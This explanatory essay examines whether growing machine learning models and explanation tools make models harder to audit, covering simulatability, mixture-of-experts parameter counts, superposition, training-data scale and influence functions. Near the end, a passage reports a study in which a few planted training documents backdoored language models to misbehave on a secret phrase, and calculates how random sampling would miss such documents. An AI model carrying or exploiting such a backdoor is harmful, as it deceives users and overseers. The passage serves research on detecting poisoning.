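# The growing complexity of machine learning models, and whether explanation tools add to their opacity

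## What complexity, opacity and explanation mean

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of from rules written by people. People choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers so that the calculation fits the examples. The finished calculation is called a model. Banks use models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to sort scans, and chatbots use them to produce text.

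For decades, machine learning models have gained more adjustable numbers, drawn on more examples, and required more elaborate procedures to build and run. Meanwhile, regulators, courts and customers want to check claims about them, for instance that a lending model treats men and women alike. An audit is a test of such a claim, and the auditor need not have built the system. Engineers also offer explanation tools, which produce an account of a model's output or inner workings for a human reader. Does the growth of models make them harder to audit? And can an explanation tool itself be so hard to understand and check that its user faces two opaque systems instead of one?

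### A score, a forest and a network

A very small model can produce a credit score. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability.

Suppose a lender uses three inputs: the average age of the applicant's accounts in years (weight 0.3), the number of late payments (weight −0.8) and the share of available credit already in use (weight −2). An applicant with six-year-old accounts, two late payments and 40% of her credit in use has a weighted sum of 1.8 − 1.6 − 0.8 = −0.6. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum, converts this to a 35% probability of repayment. If the lender requires at least 50%, it refuses the loan. With one late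 payment instead of two, the sum would be 0.2 and the probability 55%, so the lender would approve it.

The three weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program computes the prediction for a past applicant whose record shows whether she repaid, measures the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats this with the next record, usually going through the whole collection many times. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not normally choose the parameter values.

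Anyone with a calculator can follow the score and see what would have changed it, but explaining why a weight has its value requires looking at the data. Lipton describes a model that predicted pneumonia deaths and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

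A decision tree replaces the sum with a chain of yes-or-no questions (more than one late payment? accounts older than four years?) that ends in a decision. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree built from court records on delays in criminal cases. One of its questions singled out District N for its long delays, and as he was leaving he heard one judge tell another that he had always known District N was slow.

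Breiman gave a single tree only a B for prediction. He gave a forest an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. A forest consists of many trees, each grown with some random variation in the data or in the choice of questions, and it decides by majority vote. On a set of breast cancer records, the single tree was wrong in 5.9% of cases and the forest in 2.9%. In a forest of 300 trees with ten questions on each path, one loan decision depends on 3,000 answers. A reader can check any of these answers and count the votes, but she will struggle to explain why the vote went 170 to 130, because the trees contain different questions in a different order and no single tree determines the result.

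A neural network computes weighted sums in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the result on. In a common design, it passes on zero if the result is negative. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) lays out a tiny network as a worksheet, with two inputs, two layers of three units and a final sum, which makes 25 parameters. For the inputs −85 and −17, the first unit computes (−85 × −2.42) + (−17 × 0) + 0.84 = 206.54. The second unit gives 16.42, and the third gives 0 because its sum is negative. These three numbers are the layer's activation, which is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer while it processes a given input. In the next layer all three sums are negative, so the activation is three zeros. This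 leaves only the constant in the final sum, −4.78, which converts to a probability below 1%, so the output is "no".

Nearly every step is school arithmetic, but nothing on the worksheet gives a meaning to a number like 206.54. In the credit score, each product belonged to a named factor, such as late payments, whereas here the intermediate numbers mix the inputs.

Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 people to work through small models of all these types except the forest, and kept the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Half the correct answers were yes and half no, so guessing would score about 465. The tree was worked out correctly by 717 people, the logistic regression by 592 and the network by 556. The participants then had to give the answer after a small change to an input, say from −85 to −89. This time 719 got the tree right, but the number for the network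 fell to 499, statistically no better than guessing. (On the worksheet above, this change doesn't affect the answer, because the second layer still gives three zeros.) Some people needed more than half an hour for a network, and the researchers had already dropped a planned dataset with ten inputs after pilot runs.

The first task in that study is a test Lipton had called simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He did not define "reasonable", but argued that human capacity is so limited that the exact threshold matters little. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the test, a deep tree can fail it too, and a compact network may pass, so the type of model is a poor guide to the result. The result also depends on whether one counts the whole model or only the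 work for one prediction, because a single path through a tree touches few of its branches. Researchers still use the test as a design rule. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be readable, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, do far too many calculations for a person to work through by hand. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through its layers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each parameter in use requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model that uses a billion parameters needs about two billion steps per token, so a person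 doing one step a second, day and night, would need about 63 years to process a single token.

### Size, description and process

A model's complexity is usually measured by its number of parameters, mostly because that number is easy to state, but it measures only size. Complexity can also be measured by how long an adequate description of the model would have to be. Kolmogorov complexity, an older notion of this kind, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object exactly. For a model, that program would have to reproduce every decimal of every weight, and a reader who wants to know how the model works needs much less detail. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the effective complexity of an entity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental.

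A network can be much larger than a description of what it computes. Addition on a clock face is an example. On a clock with 31 hours, 20 + 15 is 4, and mathematicians call this addition modulo 31. A network for this task might have one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 512 units. It receives each of the two numbers through a set of 31 on-off switches, with one switch turned on, and returns a score for each of the 31 possible answers. This network has 47,616 weights, which would fill roughly a hundred pages if printed as decimals.

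Researchers who took networks of this sort apart found a short rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it for a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, rotates by the first angle and then by the second, and the end point gives the answer, with the wrap-around taken care of by the circle. As a formula, the score for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is a total of terms of the form

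A_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/31)

where A_k is the strength of each term. Every term is largest when c is the right answer. One circle alone is imprecise, because if the answer is 13, then 12 and 14 score almost as high. The network therefore combines several circles that turn at different speeds, the different values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the outcome in two-layer networks as a majority vote.

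*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a direct test of how good the short description is. The researchers fitted the formula to a network's scores on its training pairs only, then used the formula alone on pairs left out of training. The formula got every one of those pairs right in every training run. With 31 hours there are only 15 distinct speeds, so the formula needs a few dozen numbers at most. Doubling the hidden layer would bring the network to 95,232 weights, but the formula would not need to get longer.

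Few models do a job for which a formula exists, but parts of them may. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The model contains decimal machinery that handles different forms of addition. This is a compact account of one skill but far from an account of the whole model, and the same work cautions against speaking of *the* addition circuit, which assumes there is only one.

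The process that produced a model can also be complex. A credit score with three weights is easy to describe, but to produce it analysts might have tried thousands of inputs, discarded most, corrected the records and overridden a weight or two. The clock-face network, by contrast, has 47,616 weights but a simple origin. Its training program fits on a page and a simple rule generates its data, so "run this program with these settings" describes every weight completely. That description is useless to anyone who wants to know how the network adds. Even someone who understands the rule a trained model follows may not understand how training produced it. This gap is called learning opacity.

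### Opaque to whom

Philosophers mostly treat opacity as a relation between a machine and a person. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most later work builds on. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to what she can know about it. He added a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where her nature makes such knowledge impossible. The forest of 300 trees is opaque to an applicant who has just been refused, and perhaps less so to one who has the printouts and a week to study them. A process that takes two billion steps per token is essentially opaque to any person who would have to work through them one at a time.

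Zednik applied the definition to machine learning and asked which elements matter to whom. At a bank that uses a loan model, the teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on. The engineer needs to know which internal quantities to change when the model performs badly. An examiner needs to know whether the system complies with anti-discrimination or privacy law. A complete list of parameter values would help few of these people, and Zednik observed that developers, who already have the list, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

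In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical training in the reader, and the scale and complexity of the system. Each source calls for a different remedy. A court can order a company to disclose its model, and an applicant can hire a statistician, but neither step makes a model with a billion parameters less complex. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) restates Burrell's three sources and mentions COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it proprietary, though its documentation indicates that the model is not too complicated to understand.

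*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three levels of opacity. In "shallow" opacity, only the people affected by a decision do not know the reasons for it, and the institution could find them out if it wanted to. In "standard" opacity, the expert analysts do not know the reasons either. In "deep" opacity, even the best efforts of experts cannot remove the obstacle. Whether a given model's opacity is standard or deep depends partly on the available tools, since a better tool can reveal what experts cannot find by reading the model unaided.

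### What an explanation has to match

How much an auditor must understand about a model depends on the claim she is testing. She can check whether a lender's model gives the same answer to men and women with identical records by submitting paired applications and comparing the results, without examining how the model works. Doboszewski and Elder defend a general version of this point, arguing that astronomers can rely on an opaque method where other methods provide independent checks on its results. They see little need to push for explainable models in those settings. An auditor can therefore test some claims about an opaque model, but opacity becomes a serious obstacle when the claim concerns how the model works or situations that nobody can test beforehand.

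In such cases the auditor may turn to a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The three-weight score doesn't need one, since its calculation can serve as its own explanation. Lipton describes an early example in which researchers trained a second model to put a game-playing system's strategy into words by reproducing explanations that human players had given. Its explanations could therefore sound right but misdescribe how the system chose its moves. They might lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

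It is hard to tell from a good fit whether an explanation is faithful, even for the clock-face network. A rival to the rotating-circle method, called the pizza algorithm, also gives the right sums. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes a test with two artificial tables of scores, one made to follow each method. Each method's formula accounted for 81% of the variation in the other's table, so a reader with the wrong account of the network could still explain about four fifths of its behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. This dependence is strong in a pizza network but was very weak in theirs, which favours rotation. They could choose that measurement because they already knew both candidate algorithms.

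## Growth in the number of parameters

Researchers could analyze the clock-face network in detail partly because it is tiny by current standards. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and as of early December 2026 no larger model is available for anyone to download.

### How layers and width add up

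The length of the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token is the model's width, d. Every layer updates the list in two stages. In the attention stage, a token's list takes in information from the lists of earlier tokens. This takes four tables of d × d weights: three turn each list into the quantities that the layer compares and mixes, and the fourth turns the mixture back into a list of length d. In the feed-forward stage, the layer handles each token separately. One table stretches the list to four times its width and another shrinks it back, at 4d² weights each. A layer therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights, and a model with L layers has roughly

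12 × L × d²

parameters. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, give GPT-3 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula yields 173.9 billion. The table that turns its 50,257 possible tokens into lists adds another 0.6 billion, which brings the total very close to the published 175 billion. Doubling the number of layers doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it.

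The formula greatly underestimates the number of parameters in Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168. With those values, the formula gives 57 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the actual number.

### Mixtures of experts

The missing parameters are in the feed-forward stage. All but one of Kimi K3's layers have 896 small feed-forward networks, called experts, whereas each GPT-3 layer has a single large one. Each token passes through only 16 of them, plus two shared experts that process every token. This design is called a mixture of experts.

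In a layer with four experts that uses two per token, a small table of weights called the router turns the token's list of numbers into one score per expert, for example 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The layer keeps the two highest scores, which belong to experts 1 and 3, and skips experts 2 and 4. It then converts the two scores into shares that add up to one, commonly by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Since e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Experts 1 and 3 each process the token's list, and the layer adds 0.73 times the result of expert 1 to 0.27 times the result of expert 3. The next layer has its own router and experts. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts; training adjusts them together with the router, and the way they divide the work need not match any human category.

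Nearly all of Kimi K3's parameters appear to be in its experts, judging by the dimensions on its model card. If each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, as is usual for its type of unit, it has 33 million weights. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the total is 2.72 trillion, or 97% of the model. A token uses only 16 of these experts in each layer, which add up to 48.6 billion weights. Attention, the shared experts and the remaining parts bring the number of active parameters to 104 billion.

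Developers like mixture-of-experts designs because the amount of calculation per token depends on the active parameters, so they can add experts with almost no extra computation. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went from 192 experts to 256 while its active parameters stayed at 33 billion. *Motif 3* (2026) gives the same reason for a model with 314 billion parameters that uses 8 of 384 experts and about 13 billion parameters per token. The whole model must still fit in memory, however. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running that model on 64 or more AI chips, which few outside auditors have.

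### Growth since GPT-3

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) proposed mixtures of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, a Google translation system from 2020, at more than 600 billion parameters, with two experts per token. GShard therefore had more total parameters than GPT-3, which appeared the same year. The design became widely known with DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that upset stock markets in January 2025. Taboga (2026) compares its launch with that of Kimi K3 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*. In the 18 months between the two launches, the largest of these models grew about fourfold. Just before Kimi K3, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NDTV.

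No larger open-weight model seems to have come out since. The largest new models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which catalogues open models up to late November 2026, are versions of Kimi K3 with further training and the same number of parameters. Mistral's Large 4 is much smaller (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026), and so is Amazon's first open-weight model (Shivam, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). MiniMax's M4 comes close. Customers can already use it over the internet, and the company hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks (Mediasat, *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia*, 2026).

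| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% | Brown and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Taboga |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Raschka |
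| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Moonshot AI |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | Stanciuc |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | Shivam |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% | Mediasat |

From GPT-3 to Kimi K3 the total grew sixteenfold, while the number of parameters at work on a token fell by 40%.

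### Which count matters to someone following a computation

The number of active parameters is the relevant measure of how hard a single prediction is to follow. At one step per second, a person would need about 11,000 years to work through GPT-3's computation for one token, and about 6,600 years for Kimi K3, the largest open model of 2026. These figures exclude the work of comparing tokens with one another. By this measure Kimi K3 is easier to follow than GPT-3, though no one could work through either in a lifetime.

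Even the active parameter count can understate the computation per token, because some recent models run the same layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini, which Raschka lists, sends each token through its middle 12 layers three times. It has 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but uses 5.4 billion per token, counting repeats.

The total number of parameters matters for any claim about more than one prediction. Lipton's distinction between a whole tree and a single path through it applies here too. An auditor who has traced one prompt through Kimi K3 knows about the experts that this prompt used, but the next prompt will use others. There are about 7 × 10³³ ways to pick 16 experts out of 896, and the model makes such a selection in 92 layers. She can examine each expert separately instead of studying every combination, because a layer only adds up its experts' results, but that still leaves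 82,432 experts. She also has to explain the routing. A slight change of wording can swap the experts ranked 16th and 17th if their scores are nearly equal. If she wants to show that a model cannot do something, any expert that none of her test prompts activated is a gap in her evidence.

### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts each model gets right.

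The reasoning is that skills can be compressed but facts mostly cannot. With better training, a small new model can match a large old one on reasoning tests. But the year a particular museum opened can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that answers without looking it up must have stored it. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes 9 bits. Earlier experiments put the capacity of language models at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so one such year takes roughly three to five parameters. Li's data on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 are consistent with this reasoning. Newer models were not measurably better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size, while scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month.

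Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, then dropped 89 that an audit flagged, mostly for ambiguous names. Six reference models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion does not. Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of work associated with her. Li then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

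score = α · log₁₀(parameters) + β

The slope α is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Li uses the same line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, or 3.5 trillion. Both companies have since released newer models.

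Because scores rise with the logarithm of model size, small errors in a score produce large errors in the estimated size. One percentage point changes the estimate by about 16%, and ten points change it more than fourfold. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% band extended to a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, that band runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. The real uncertainty is wider, because only two models of known size have more than one trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

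Raschka's catalogue gives the sizes of at least four models on Li's list of closed models, so those estimates can be checked independently. MiniMax M3 has 428 billion parameters (estimated at 313 billion), and Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 Pro has 1.02 trillion (estimated at 1.4 trillion). The smaller MiMo v2.5 has 310 billion, less than half the estimated 705 billion. Tencent's Hy3 Preview has 295 billion, but the method gives 1.4 trillion, with a band that starts at 433 billion. The method therefore can't establish that any particular closed model is larger than Kimi K3, though it is plausible that some are.

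In the same study, the total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores among 41 mixture-of-experts models, and the active count for 41%. The facts appear to be spread across all the experts, including those that are inactive for most tokens.

### More features than dimensions

Whether a bigger model is harder to understand depends on what its parameters represent. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed why networks often don't give each feature its own unit, so a reader often can't label the units one by one.

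"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it kept all five as directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

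A network can represent five features in two dimensions by spacing their directions 72° apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is cos 72° = 0.31, and the reading along each of the other two is −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the active feature remains. When two features that aren't neighbours are active, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and disappears, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and appears to be present. These errors do little harm as long as features are rare and seldom occur together.

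Wide networks have far more room to represent features as overlapping directions. Two random directions in a space with 7,168 dimensions, the width of Kimi K3, typically overlap by about 1%, so the space can hold many more than 7,168 features with only slight interference. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 features in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found many features represented by combinations of units that each also responded to unrelated things. Someone who examines such a model one unit at a time will therefore misread it, and can't infer the number of features from the number of units.

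Growth does not necessarily make models more opaque. Networks use superposition because they have too few dimensions, and a wider network has more, so a fixed set of features should be easier to separate. However, larger models also learn more features, just as they learn rarer facts in Li's test. Gurnee and colleagues found that as models grew, some features gained their own unit, others split into finer features, and many did not change.

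### Large networks and simple functions

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, found that as a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and beyond that size it often drops lower than it was before the peak. Statisticians had long taught that a model with too many parameters fits chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new cases, which describes the curve only up to the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, observed the same curve in image networks and in transformers for translation.

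A model with two weights and one training example shows how extra parameters can be harmless. Both inputs are 1 and the target is 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 101 and −99. Training that starts from zero moves both weights by the same amount at every step and ends at 1 and 1. The extra parameter makes solutions with extreme weights possible, but training finds one with small weights. With one weight per example, the only exact fit might have extreme weights. The evidence applies only partly to language models, since most of them train on many more tokens than they have parameters.

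There is also evidence that networks favour simple functions before any training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, filled small networks with random weights and recorded which function each one computed. The networks had seven on-off inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Some functions turned up repeatedly, which would almost never happen if all were equally likely, and these functions had short descriptions. The clock-face network fits this pattern because its formula is short.

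But a large network can also learn something that has no short description. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gave 50,000 training pictures random labels from ten categories. A standard image network with about 1.6 million parameters learned every label. No rule connects the pictures to random labels, so a description of what this network learned has to include the full list of labels, about 166,000 bits. With the true labels, a network of the same size learned patterns that also worked on new pictures, so the difference came from the data and not the number of parameters.

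Language models learn from data that follows rules, such as grammar and arithmetic, and from facts that have to be stored one by one, such as the years museums opened. Li's results suggest that the largest models store a great many such facts. Part of the description of Kimi K3 would then be long like an encyclopedia, with entries that are easy to read one at a time. But in the model itself, superposition can mix those entries together in the same weights.

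## Growth in training data

A model can store the year a museum opened only if that year appeared in its training text. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned could therefore start with that text. For large models in 2026, the text often contains 15 trillion tokens or more, and usually only the developer has it.

### Why bigger models get more text

On top of the two operations per active parameter and token that running a model takes, training needs about four more to work out how each parameter should move. With N active parameters and D training tokens, the total computation is

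C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the common approximation that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each training token. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies then trained models with up to 530 billion parameters on about as much text as GPT-3.

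Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token. E is the part of that error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. If a developer enlarges only the model, the third term stays the same, and adding parameters eventually does little to reduce the error. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the computation should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens.

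To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and it beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, by which GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

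Developers have since moved far beyond the rule. Trinity Large, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the American company Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters and activates 13 billion of them for each token. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), it was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, or 42.5 per parameter and about 1,300 per active parameter. The K2-Horizon models, which the K2 Team (2026) describes in *K2-Horizon*, come from a university in Abu Dhabi and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

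| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion (all) | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion (all) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 | *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) |
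| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 42.5 | 1,308 | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion (23 billion) | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 657 | K2 Team |
| K2-Horizon "7B" | 9 billion (all) | 22 trillion | 2,444 | 2,444 | K2 Team |

The main reason developers exceed the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters is the cost of running a model. The ratio minimises error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers exceed it deliberately to get a small model that is cheap to use. Trinity Large, for example, took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same computation would have gone into training a model with about 105 billion parameters, all active, on 2.1 trillion tokens. That model would have needed eight times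 as much computation as Trinity Large to produce each token.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters has never been fixed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, mentions evidence that it should be lower for developers with better text.

### How long it would take to read

Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and a token averages 4.84 bytes in English text. If a word with its space takes about six bytes, the corpus comes to nearly 14 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 110,000 years to finish it. This estimate treats the whole corpus as English prose, though some of it is code, which people read more slowly.

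One person reading nonstop would need about 1,900 years to read GPT-3's training text. A thousand people reading eight hours a day could finish it in about six years, but they would need more than three centuries to read Trinity Large's.

### Text that models choose and write

Developers don't read the training text themselves, so they use other models to select it. The K2 Team ran three small classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and sorted each into one of 20 quality levels according to its best score. The top two levels hold 28% of the tokens. To explain why a given page ended up in the high-quality set, an auditor would have to explain the output of three more models.

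Models also write a growing share of the training text. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion are rephrased web pages, such as an article turned into questions and answers. Another trillion are in other languages, and 800 billion are code. Arcee drew the model's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40%.

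K2-Horizon's corpus of 22 trillion tokens includes about 10 trillion synthetic ones, most of which the K2 Team did not verify. Nobody checked the mathematical solutions against reference answers or ran the generated code. The team argues that a model learns from every token separately, so a solution containing "2 + 2 = 5" has one wrong token but thousands of others that still show valid steps. Strict checking would discard the whole solution. This may well be right for training, but an auditor who finds a false statement in the corpus may have no human author or source to trace it to. More than a trillion tokens of the mathematical solutions came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and neither company has published what its model was trained on.

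Most developers don't publish their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required under the Open Source Initiative's definition. In such releases, "open" usually means only that anyone can download the weights. Arcee's report describes its training data mix in a few paragraphs but doesn't list the documents.

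Some developers do release their training data. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The K2-Horizon release, which came out two months after Mozilla's report, includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved stages of its six models, the logs of 58 training runs and the code that produced the synthetic text. An outsider can search this corpus for a name or a phrase, and can compare two models that received identical batches of text, but the corpus is too large for one person to read.

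### What a sample can catch

A researcher can still read a sample of the data. The K2 Team wrote a small program that displays random documents, and credits it with exposing many faults in the data. Sampling works well for common faults. More than half of the 8.1 million hard mathematics problems that the team had collected for one part of its corpus involved deciding whether some large number was prime, and anyone who looked at twenty of them would have noticed. A reader needs about 300 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one document in a hundred.

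A few documents in the training data can be enough to change a model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to make each model misbehave only when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. The number of documents needed was small and nearly the same for every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack.

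The evidence is limited because the models were small by the standards of 2026, the hidden behaviours were simple, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. But if the pattern holds for larger models, checking a random sample of the training data becomes less useful as corpora grow. If someone planted 1,000 documents among K2-Horizon's 7.75 billion web pages, an inspector who read 10,000 random pages would have about a 0.13% chance of seeing even one of them. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 23 million pages, which would take about 400 years at three minutes a page and eight hours a day. She would also have to recognise the planted page. If the corpus doubled and the attacker still needed only 1,000 documents, she would have to read twice as many pages for the same chance of seeing one.

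### Tracing an output back to training examples

An auditor can also start from something the model does and look for the training examples responsible, a task called training-data attribution. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results. Repeating this for each of billions of documents would be too expensive for anyone.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training example z for an output z′ as

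I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the error on z. It lists how fast that error changes as each parameter changes, which measures how strongly z pulls on each one. The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how the average training error curves around the finished model. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts z's pull into a shift in the parameters. Removing z shifts them only slightly where the error curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and much more where the error is nearly flat. The first term, ∇L(z′), converts the shift into a change in the error on the output. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in that error if z had been missing.

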